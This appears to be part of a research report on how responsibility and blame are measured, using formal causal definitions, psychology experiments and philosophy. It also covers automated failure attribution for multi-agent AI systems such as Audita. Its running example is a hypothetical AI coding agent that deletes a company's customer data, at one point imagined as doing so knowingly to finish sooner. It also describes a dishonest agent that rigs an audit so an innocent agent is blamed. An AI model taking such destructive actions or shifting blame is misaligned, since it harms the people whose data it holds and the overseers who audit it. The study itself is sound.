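Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgments of responsibility follow any of the formulas. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play a game with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated figure. For some participants, the team won only if every answer was within 2 of the correct one. For others, the team won if at least one answer was exact, and for a third group, it won if the four errors added up to no more than 6. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

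Suppose the first rule applies and the players miss by 4, 1, 2 and 3. Two players have failed, so neither could have saved the team alone. The but-for test gives everyone 0. The Chockler–Halpern formula gives 1/2 to each of the two who failed, or 5 on the rating scale, and 0 to the others. A third model rates players by the size of their errors. Across participants, the median correlation with their ratings was 0.61 for the Chockler–Halpern formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the error model. The formula fit best for 52 of the 69 participants, and the error model for the other 17. Participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when a smaller error would still have made the team fail.

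The players all had the same role in this game, so people might just have been dividing the blame among everyone who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this by giving team members different roles. Its first experiment asked 83 students about a cooking contest. Chefs A and B each make a starter, C makes the main course and D makes dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. A second experiment used the same structure for a computer game and had 61 students rate each player's blame for a loss from 0 to 10. The results for player A, who failed every time, were as follows.

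| Who succeeded | A's Chockler–Halpern score | A's average blame |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B only | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C only | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 6.95 |

A got much less blame when B succeeded than when C did, since B had already done what A failed to do. If people simply divided blame among those who failed, the two cases would have been rated the same. The formula fits the third row less well. It predicts a clear rise from the first row, but the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 was not statistically significant.

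Participants also departed from the formula when everyone failed. All four players then score 1/3, because each becomes decisive after two changes, but people blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues noticed that A has only one route to becoming decisive, which is for C and D both to succeed. C has two, because D could succeed along with either A or B. They therefore proposed a formula that counts every minimal route. If the routes need n₁, n₂, …, nₖ changes, then

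N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ),

and responsibility is 1/(N + 1), as before. A player who is already decisive gets 1. C's two routes of two changes each give N = 1 and a score of 1/2, while A stays at 1/3.

For the deletion, the new formula gives the operator a higher score than the vendor or the reviewer. Either a working filter or an attentive reviewer would have made the credentials decisive, so N is 1/2 and the credentials score 2/3. The filter and the approval could each have become decisive in only one way, so they stay at 1/2, while the command stays at 1.

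A third experiment, with 40 people, tested the formula on a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or A and B both succeed. When everyone fails, the formula gives 0.6 to D, 1/2 to C, and 1/3 to A and B. The average blame, out of 20, was 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, 13.00 for A and 13.35 for B. This order matches the formula's prediction, whereas the Chockler–Halpern formula gives C and D the same score. The rule for winning has the same form as the rule for the deletion, with D in place of the command. But participants judged losses, for which the sufficient and preventing sets are swapped, so the experiment did not directly test the credentials' score of 2/3.

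D may also have got the most blame because D's success was essential from the start, and people may expect more of someone in that position. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, tested this by asking 40 people how critical a player was before the game, and how responsible the player was once the results were known. When one success would have been enough and all four players failed, each player was decisive. When all four had to succeed and all four failed, each player's Chockler–Halpern score was only 1/4, yet participants held a player more responsible in this second case.

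The number of changes still mattered. The average responsibility rating for a player in an essential role was 48 out of 100 when two changes were needed, 58 when one was needed, and at least 82 when the player was decisive. But when one change was needed in both cases, an essential player was rated 66 and a player with two possible substitutes was rated 25. The Chockler–Halpern formula alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a weighted combination of the formula and the player's role before the game correlated at 0.90.

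The deletion command scores 1 whether or not the company had other safeguards. These results suggest that people would hold the developer more responsible if the model's own restraint had been the only safeguard.

### Unusual causes and uncertain ratings

People also consider how unusual each cause was. Illari and colleagues describe a game in which a player wins by rolling a six and tossing heads. Both are necessary, and each has a Chockler–Halpern score of 1, but people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. If either result would have been enough and both happen, people instead rate the heads as more of a cause. Several research groups have found this pattern with different rating scales.

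The effect could separate the vendor from the reviewer, who tie on all six measures. The route through the checks required both failures. If the reviewer usually approved commands without reading them but the filter was almost never off, people would probably see the filter being off as the more important cause. None of the six measures takes this into account. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking contains the right kind of information, but that information is used to decide which changes count.

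Baron and colleagues doubt that such ratings show that people believe in degrees of causation, because someone who chooses the middle of a scale may be unsure whether a factor was a cause at all. They cite *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022), by the psychologist Kevin O'Neill and colleagues, which provides some support for this. Most ratings in four earlier studies were all-or-nothing, and in a new experiment people tended to give graded answers when they were less confident.

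A second experiment in the same paper, however, used stories in which businesses dump waste, and varied how many did so and how many were needed for contamination. According to Illari and colleagues, people rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, without becoming less confident. Some were completely certain that something was a weak cause. Doubt therefore explains some middling ratings but not all of them. A single scale can easily mix doubt with judgments that a cause is weak. This is especially likely because how normal a cause is also affects people's confidence, as O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) found among 3,020 participants in *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*.

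### Dividing blame between people and AI

People's judgments of responsibility can change when one team member is an AI system, even if the causal structure stays the same. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. They read about two-member teams at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human. The best-fitting explanation was that people saw the AI system as having less autonomy.

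People sometimes blame the AI system more than the human. In a hacking scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when the human and the AI system both had moderate agency, participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever of them carried out the hacking.

Experiments like these can show that a formula fails to describe how people judge. The team games are evidence against the but-for test and against dividing blame equally among those who failed, and they support counting routes over counting only the shortest one. Such experiments can't show that a formula is right, because there was no independent fact about responsibility to check the ratings against. People also judge by things that a measure of causal contribution should leave out, such as the size of an error that made no difference to the result. A lawyer predicting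 a jury's decision needs to know about these tendencies, but an engineer looking for single points of failure has good reason to ignore them.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the lawyer's problem in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including one about lost data. Each person divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. 36% of participants assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

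The percentages had to add up to 100 again, so someone's share had to rise. Some of the AI system's share went to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation. The measures in this report assign the model's command to its developer, but jurors might not do the same. In the deletion, the company that used the agent is also the victim, so any blame that moved this way would fall on the operator.

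## When does a cause deserve blame?

The vendor and the reviewer tie on all six measures of responsibility for the deletion, but most people would want to know what each of them knew before blaming them equally. Someone can cause a disaster they had no way to foresee. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given certain beliefs.

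### Expected responsibility

An agent can be unsure about the facts, such as whether a filter is on, and about how things work, such as whether administrator credentials override the filter. Halpern covers both by defining a situation as a structural model together with a set of circumstances. To find the degree of blame for an act, we list the situations the agent considered possible before acting. For each situation, we multiply the act's degree of responsibility by the situation's probability, and then we add the results.

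Suppose Suzy is about to throw her rock and considers four situations equally likely. The bottle may already be broken, her rock and Billy's may hit it together, hers may hit first, or Billy may not throw. Under the original definition, her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, respectively, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

Blame and responsibility can differ sharply. In the firing squad described earlier, only the marksman with the live bullet has any responsibility, and his degree is 1. If all ten marksmen thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullet would have a degree of blame of 1 by his own beliefs, but a degree of responsibility of 0.

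### Whose beliefs?

A doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about this side effect, so the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But the medical literature documents the side effect, and a doctor who had read it would have checked the patient's blood pressure, so the degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. We could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, when the drug looks like a more probable cause than before. Halpern's definition works with any of these three sets of beliefs, and he notes that different legal theories have treated each as relevant.

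In the deletion case, assume the approval screen showed that the filter was off, so the reviewer could be unsure only about the command and the credentials.

| Situation | Responsibility of the approval | Reviewer's actual beliefs | Beliefs after reading the command | Beliefs after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command is harmless | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| It is destructive, and the credentials are restricted | 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 |
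| It is destructive, and the agent has administrator credentials | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.08** | **0.80** | **0.50** |

Under the reviewer's actual beliefs, blame is 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08. Reading the command would have ruled out the first situation without changing the odds between the other two, which raises the blame to 0.80. The higher figure is more reasonable because the reviewer's ignorance came from not reading the command, and reading it was their job. In hindsight the figure is only 0.50, because the credentials turned out to make the approval unnecessary, but the reviewer had no right to count on that.

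The same method can break the tie with the vendor. Suppose the vendor knew that the filter was off and expected a destructive command sooner or later, but could reasonably expect the reviewer to refuse three out of four. With the same odds on the credentials, the vendor's blame is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. If the vendor should have known that reviewers approve nine out of ten commands unread, its blame rises to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The dispute is now about what each party knew, and evidence of that can be hard to get because, as Halpern observes, companies often try to hide it by deleting emails.

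### The cost of acting otherwise

Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. Bob knew that Tom would die, but few people would blame him. To handle such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include the cost of the alternative. Let δ be the amount by which the act, compared with an alternative, raised the probability of the bad outcome (or 0 if it didn't raise it). Let c be the extra cost of the alternative, again counted as 0 if there was none. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

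δ × (N − c)/N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. A large N means that cost is hardly an excuse.

A reviewer who had read the command would have expected certain loss from approving it and a 0.40 chance of loss from refusing, so δ is 0.60. If refusing would have cost 5 units in delays, blameworthiness is 0.54 when N is 50 and 0.30 when N is 10. The theory does not specify a value for N. Even without costs, blameworthiness is 0.60, which is lower than the 0.80 in the table because this formula adds zero for the situation in which the credentials would have destroyed the data anyway, while the Chockler–Halpern score for that situation is 1/2.

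Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act been unable to affect that outcome. Suppose the customer data was going to disappear anyway. If the coding agent would still have issued the command because it wanted to clear out old files, the loss was a side effect. If its only reason for the command was to free up disk space by deleting the database, it would not have issued it, so it intended the deletion.

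This test needs a correction when an agent has two motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would have been reason enough. If he had no power over one of the deaths, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so by the simple test he intended neither. The correction is to consider both outcomes together, then drop any that aren't needed. The but-for test fails in the same way when a failure is overdetermined, and its remedy is similar. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how to combine intention with blameworthiness.

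### Conditions for an AI system

Beckers proposes three conditions under which an agent, including an AI system, is morally responsible for an outcome. The agent must have had control over the act, the act must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could avoid responsibility by acting differently. For current AI systems, he counts any action that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, so meeting the conditions does not make a system blameworthy.

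Beckers's account has the same structure as Braham and van Hees's, but he changes two of its parts. Their causal condition is the direct form of the NESS test, which doesn't cover chains of causes. If the test is extended to chains, an assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of a death by someone else's bullet. This problem led Beckers to his counterfactual version. He adds a case in which the assassin mistakes his gun for a flare gun and believes that firing it would warn the victim. Under the extended test, the assassin would then be responsible for the death because he did not shoot.

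The other change concerns belief. Braham and van Hees hold agents responsible if they failed to minimize the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers gives a counterexample in which two assassins each control a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But one detonator works only when switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, so leaving switch 2 off can also be a cause of the explosion. The probability that his choice will be a cause is 0.6 if he leaves the switch off and 0.4 if he turns it on. On Braham and van Hees's condition he isn't responsible, though he made the explosion certain. The wiring is contrived, but it separates the probability of causing the explosion from the probability of the explosion itself.

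Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only the probability of the outcome, which creates a different problem. If every member of a firing squad has a live bullet and is certain that the others will shoot, no one's shot changes the probability of death, so nobody is responsible under their account. Beckers therefore also considers the probability that the agent causes the outcome. An agent meets his condition if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. A reviewer who approved the command knowing that the credentials would override any refusal would be responsible under this rule.

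Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the first difference in probability plus the second multiplied by a weight, α, whose value he leaves open. For a reviewer who had read the command, the first difference is 0.60 and the second is 1, because approving was certain to be a cause and refusing could not be one. The reviewer's degree of responsibility is therefore 0.60 + α, and the total can exceed 1.

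This measure gives another way to distinguish the vendor's responsibility from the reviewer's. When an outcome needs two acts, the agent who does something unusual can expect the other to act as usual, and so expect its own act to matter more. If reviewers usually approved without reading and the filter was almost never off, the vendor would be more responsible. The experiments on unusual causes found the same pattern.

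### Can the model itself be to blame?

These formulas need only probabilities, and in some cases costs or preferences, so we could apply them to the coding agent as easily as to the reviewer. But they don't settle whether the agent deserves blame or is only a factor in the failure, as a short circuit would be.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and answer for it. We blame someone for a deliberate deception, but not for harm done during an epileptic seizure. To make such a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks a model's output is similar. Choosing words partly at random does not make the model their author.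 Keshet therefore concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

Part of this argument depends on how poorly models connect words to the world, and Keshet cites evidence that models underuse visual and audio input. That evidence could weaken as models improve. The claim that a model doesn't own its actions is harder to test, because Keshet counts even a model's written reasoning as statistical selection, however much it resembles deliberation.

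Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend a more limited kind of blame. It is fitting to think someone cruel if she steps on your foot to hurt you, but not if she was pushed, because then the act reveals nothing bad about her. They argue that an AI system's behavior can also express a lack of good will. They compare this to the case of Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would take time. Blaming an AI system for similar indifference could serve as a protest or affirm a norm, even if the system can't take part in a moral conversation. Such blame would not imply that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification.

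On this view, the coding agent's reasons matter. Mistaking the database for old files would be an error, while knowingly deleting customer data to finish sooner would look more like Travis's indifference. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a study by the philosopher Frank Martela, who goes further and concludes that generative AI agents have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions, the three conditions for what he calls functional free will.

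In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for the people who build it to avoid responsibility. That is a reason to be careful how we talk about AI, but it doesn't show whether AI systems are moral agents. People's ordinary judgments may offer some protection against this shift of responsibility. In experiments from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants still tended to hold humans causally responsible when the AI system chose and carried out the means.

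Altehenger and colleagues could be right about their limited kind of blame even if Keshet is right about full responsibility. On either view, the developer may still be responsible. An investigator who concludes that the command showed disregard for the customer's data can still ask what the developer knew about the model's tendency to issue such commands.

### When nobody is much to blame

In a variant of the case, all four parties have good reasons for what they believe, and the approval screen no longer shows whether the filter is on. In the last three rows of the table, a destructive command is certain to come, and the odds on the credentials for the vendor and the reviewer are the same as before.

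| Party | Reasonable belief | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 in 100 deployments like this leads to a destructive command | at most 0.01 |
| Operator | there is a 0.05 chance that the credentials override the checks | at most 0.05 |
| Vendor | there is a 0.05 chance that the reviewer approves | 0.04 |
| Reviewer | there is a 0.05 chance that the filter is off | 0.04 |

The company has lost all its customer data, yet the four degrees of blame add up to at most 0.14. The vendor relied on the reviewer, and the reviewer relied on the filter. An operator who knew that the credentials overrode the checks could not use trust in the checks as an excuse, because the better the checks worked, the more likely the credentials were to determine whether the data was lost.

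*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) discusses the same problem with 100 fishermen. If at least ten overfish, all the fish in the lake die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each is almost blameless, yet together they could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blameworthiness, which depends on how much its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and is discounted according to how difficult coordinating would have been. Fishermen who share no common language are less to blame than fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines.

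They then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value. It is the only method that assigns all the blame, ignores the agents' names, and never lowers an agent's blame when their contribution to every group's blameworthiness stays the same or rises.

In one example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no. One of these five believes that each colleague has a 60% chance of voting yes and that members can raise this chance by putting pressure on each other. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and her share is 0.073. Her share would be 0.120 if changing her vote cost her 500 units instead of 2,000. A member with the same beliefs who votes yes still has a share of 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others.

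If the four parties to the deletion had known all the facts and could have coordinated at no cost, this method would give the Shapley shares already computed. If any joint repair would instead have cost half of N, while the developer could still have stopped the command alone at no cost, the developer's share would be 19/24 and the others' shares 3/24, 1/24 and 1/24. When cooperation is costly, a party that could have prevented the outcome alone gets more of the blame.

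The philosopher David Cooper's work suggests an objection. He compared a group's responsibility to the flavor of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. If he is right, the group can be to blame for the deletion without the reviewer bearing 1/24 of that blame.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody is responsible for. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the term. In the first, an AI system acts so autonomously that its designers and users lack the control or knowledge needed for responsibility, and the system can't be responsible either. In the second, the way a group makes decisions leaves no single member responsible for the result.

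The three-factory example in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* illustrates the second use. Any two of the factories can kill a lake's fish, and a factory counts as responsible only if it could have guaranteed the survival of the fish that died. If all three choose their lakes at once, none could have guaranteed this, so none is responsible. If they choose in turn and the first two pick different lakes, the third decides which fish die and is responsible. If the first two both pick Lake B, no factory is responsible, because each of the first two would still have needed a later factory to choose well.

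By this standard, the deletion leaves a gap only if nobody answers for the model's command. The developer could have guaranteed the data's safety by ensuring that the model never issued that command. None of the others (the operator, the vendor and the reviewer) could have guaranteed it alone. The two uses of the term coincide here, because treating the command as no one's act leaves a group in which no single member is responsible.

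Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see all earlier choices, a process can avoid every gap of the second kind only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group's choices may determine who decides, but that agent then decides alone. A company that wanted someone to be individually responsible for every possible loss would therefore have to give up safeguards that rely on several people.

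*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap blamed on AI reduces to older problems about collective agency and harms with many contributors. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept incoherent and think it distracts from gaps in control. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to dismiss the accident as bad luck.

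If passing the NESS test is enough for causation, all four parties to the deletion plausibly owe the company's customers such an answer, even with degrees of blame of 0.05 or less. But a party can give one only if it still exists and can be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind shell companies. For such cases, it proposes finding ways to hold the AI system itself accountable, whether or not the system can deserve blame.

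## Can software assign responsibility when AI agents fail?

Every calculation so far started from a known formula for the deletion. After a real failure, someone has to work out that formula from the records, which is harder when several AI agents were sending each other messages and commands. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this work, which they call failure attribution.

### Naming one culprit

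Later benchmarks have followed the format of Who&When, which was released in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which language-model agents work together. For each failure, annotators marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. According to *Audit Without Verification* (2026), the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent but only 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

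Scores have risen since then. On logs from automatically generated systems, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 71.2% accuracy for agents and 55.2% for steps. On logs from hand-built systems, its step accuracy is 29.3%. CHIEF, the method described in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has the same step accuracy on those logs and finds the right agent in 77.6% of cases. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both parts of the benchmark, but steps remain much harder to identify than agents.

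All these scores rest on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. Wang and colleagues give the usual definition, in which an action is a decisive error if correcting it would have made the run succeed. They acknowledge that a run can contain several decisive errors, and they take the earliest as the root cause. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the deletion case, this method names the model's command as the root cause and leaves out the credentials, the filter and the approval.

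*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different rule, which places blame on the step at which failure became inevitable. An agent that was supposed to catch an earlier mistake but missed it gets the blame. Suppose the coding agent had only ordinary credentials. The data could still be saved until the reviewer approved the command, so the reviewer is to blame under this rule, while the earlier command is to blame under Who&When's rule. If the coding agent has administrator credentials, the reviewer can no longer save the data, and the model is to blame under both rules. The operator's mistake therefore clears the reviewer, but the operator isn't blamed under either rule.

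*DCFA* (2026) defends the search for one decisive error on the grounds that it finds the most useful point for a repair. That makes sense when one team controls the whole system, but the search is less useful when four parties each control a part and the result identifies only one of them.

Newer test sets have better evidence for their labels but keep the same assumption. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted an error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The inserted error is therefore always a but-for cause, so the collection can't test whether a method recognizes a failure with no but-for cause. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have more than one acceptable answer.

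Du and Chen looked for what the original Who&When labels leave out. In 58.7% of the logs, a verifier or orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) did not flag the decisive error and was not the agent labeled as at fault. Nobody can re-run these logs, so it is unknown how often flagging the error would have saved the run.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen's auditing system, Audita, is designed to return several causes with a degree of responsibility for each. Ordinary logs don't prove who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing, so Audita starts by securing the record. Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. A recorder regularly publishes a hash of the latest messages. This short code no longer matches the messages if anyone alters or removes one.

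To investigate a failure, someone declares the outcome in question, such as "the customer data is gone". Audita traces the signed messages that led to it and then works in four steps:

1. **Gate.** Audita removes every command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a late approval.
2. **Grade.** It finds the minimal causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and scores each party by the smallest one that includes its conduct. An omission, such as a required halt that nobody sent, has its own variable. For the deletion, the command scores 1 and the other three factors score 1/2.
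3. **Re-run.** It runs the incident again without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
4. **Verdict.** It reports separately what each party's duties were (duty), whether the party violated them (breach), whether the violation made a difference (causation), and how bad the outcome was (harm).

This structure comes from negligence law. It allows verdicts that a single label can't express. For example, the reviewer may have breached a duty by approving the command unread, even though the approval came too late to affect the outcome. A party may also have helped cause the loss without doing anything wrong. Du and Chen count a party as culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome.

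An exact re-run takes more than fixed weights and random seeds. Investigators also have to replay one run at a time on an idle server, because processing requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. For a model that runs on someone else's servers, Audita compares failure rates over many runs. If δ is the required reduction in risk, α is the accepted chance of a false report, and n is the number of runs with and without the cause, the observed failure rate must fall by at least

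δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n).

With α at 5%, the second term is about 30 percentage points for 100 runs of each kind and about 9 for 1,000, so confirming small effects takes many runs.

Missing evidence turns a score into a range. Suppose someone erases the record of the administrator credentials. The sealed hash still shows that an entry is missing and who wrote it, so Audita calculates the scores both with and without the credentials. The vendor's score for the filter becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because the filter would have been decisive if the agent had only ordinary credentials. The operator's score becomes a range from 0 to 1/2, so erasing the record can't clear the operator, and Audita notes that the missing entry was the operator's.

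### Testing Audita

Du and Chen's main test used a team of AI agents solving school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers working in parallel, an aggregator required to combine their answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier. Du and Chen inserted faults, ran three sets of 480 cases, and measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the correct ones.

| Method | Average error |
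|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its duty findings | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, allowed to see the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, deployable version | 0.159 |

The deployable version does not have access to the correct answer to a problem. Having the answer doesn't help, because a solver can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. The version with the answers counts that mistake as a breach, but the scoring does not. The gap between the two versions is small compared with the variation among the three sets.

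Nearly all the failures in this test were joint, with both a solver and the aggregator responsible. Du and Chen put the proportion at 95–98%, although their count for one of the sets, 43 of 47, is 91%. The result depends partly on the team's design. They gave the aggregator a duty that would have prevented almost every failure if performed, so the aggregator became a but-for cause whenever it neglected that duty.

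### What the errors measure

The scores treated as correct in this test are Chockler–Halpern scores, limited to agents that breached a duty. Audita is built to calculate the same scores. The Shapley value does not account for duties, so some of its error comes from measuring something different.

One case from CulpaBench, Du and Chen's collection of simulated robot accidents, shows how large that disagreement can be. Two planners each send an unsafe command, and either command is enough to cause an accident. A dispatcher passes the commands on and a robot carries them out. The accident happens if

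(planner 1 OR planner 2) AND dispatcher AND robot.

The Shapley value gives each planner 1/12, and gives the dispatcher and the robot 5/12 each because the accident needs both of them. Du and Chen's correct scores are 1/2 for each planner and 0 for the dispatcher and the robot, which only relayed orders. Half the sum of the differences is 5/6, or 0.833, the error Du and Chen report for the Shapley value here. All of this error comes from counting causes that breached no duty, not from a mistake about the facts of the accident. Audita without its duty findings also counts such causes, and its error is 0.667.

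The mathematics test showed the same effect, with Audita doing worse than the Shapley value when its duty findings were left out. With the smallest of the three models that Du and Chen tried, Audita did worse even with those findings included. Its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

Audita's error on the main CulpaBench cases is zero. Du and Chen computed the correct scores with separate code but from the same definitions, so the result is good evidence that the program works, but not that the definitions are right.

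The tests are more informative where the answer doesn't depend on the choice of measure. In 300 simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and no participant was at fault. Audita blamed nobody, but the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent a required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the list of candidates included whoever should have sent the halt. The judge model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is far behind the best current models, so newer judges may do better.

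A better model would still misjudge some accidents if it read only the transcript. CulpaBench includes pairs of accidents with identical transcripts, although a second command reached the robot in one accident and met a locked mechanism in the other. A judge that reads only the transcript must give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong.

Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents, and none of those accidents was overdetermined. Whenever several things had gone wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Du and Chen took their overdetermined cases from legal and philosophical writing instead. Overdetermined failures may be rare in factories, or investigators may stop looking once they have one complete explanation.

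### How much depends on the duties

Whoever writes the list of duties decides much of the verdict in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. In the deletion, the operator's score is 1/2 whatever the rules are. The operator is culpable if the registered duties forbid administrator credentials for AI agents, but if they don't mention credentials, Audita reports that the operator was involved but breached nothing.

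Audita still needs the duties because a causal score alone can be manipulated. Du and Chen show that a dishonest participant can arrange its own conduct so that an accident comes to depend on an agent that followed every rule. In 600 simulated incidents, this raised the innocent agent's causal score to 1 every time. Re-running the incident confirms the score, because the accident really did depend on that agent. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because the agent had breached no duty, and Audita identified the participant that had arranged the situation.

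Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, an auditor that works only from the record cannot both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm, whatever standard of duty it applies. To do both, the auditor would have to know the right answers, which means solving the original task.

Audita has practical limits too. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, Audita could not detect an average of 0.157 of the responsibility. It also can't re-run old logs. On Who&When, a reduced version that only reads the text found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the 41–51% range of ordinary language-model judges.

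### Other methods that can return several causes

Most other methods from 2026 either analyze the log more closely or change one step at a time. Wang and colleagues' CHIEF turns the log into a graph that shows which steps supplied information to which others. It then traces errors backward, separating the step that introduced false information from later steps that merely used it, and drops errors the agents later corrected. The graph can contain several candidate steps, but CHIEF is built to return one.

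*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of possible error types. For each type, a language model checks whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements". The model names the agents responsible only if the log supports the hypothesis, and it can name several.

VerifyMAS is still often wrong. Qiao and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of reported errors that are real with the proportion of real errors that the method finds. When the method had to identify both the agent and the type of error, the best version scored about 12 out of 100 on one benchmark, and no version exceeded 7.4 on Who&When. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping humans in control of assigning causes, which seems sensible given these results.

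*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ranks the candidate causes when a failure has several. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step at a time and reruns the rest where possible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose again at a given step, measures how the range of outcomes shifts, and uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps.

| Method | Can it return several causes? | Does it re-run the failure? |
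|---|---|---|
| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | no, it keeps the earliest | no |
| VerifyMAS (Qiao and colleagues) | yes, as a list of agents and errors | no |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution* | yes, as a ranking | no |
| *CausalFlow* | only steps that are decisive alone | yes, where possible |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | yes, with shares | yes |
| Audita (Du and Chen) | yes, as minimal sets with scores | yes |

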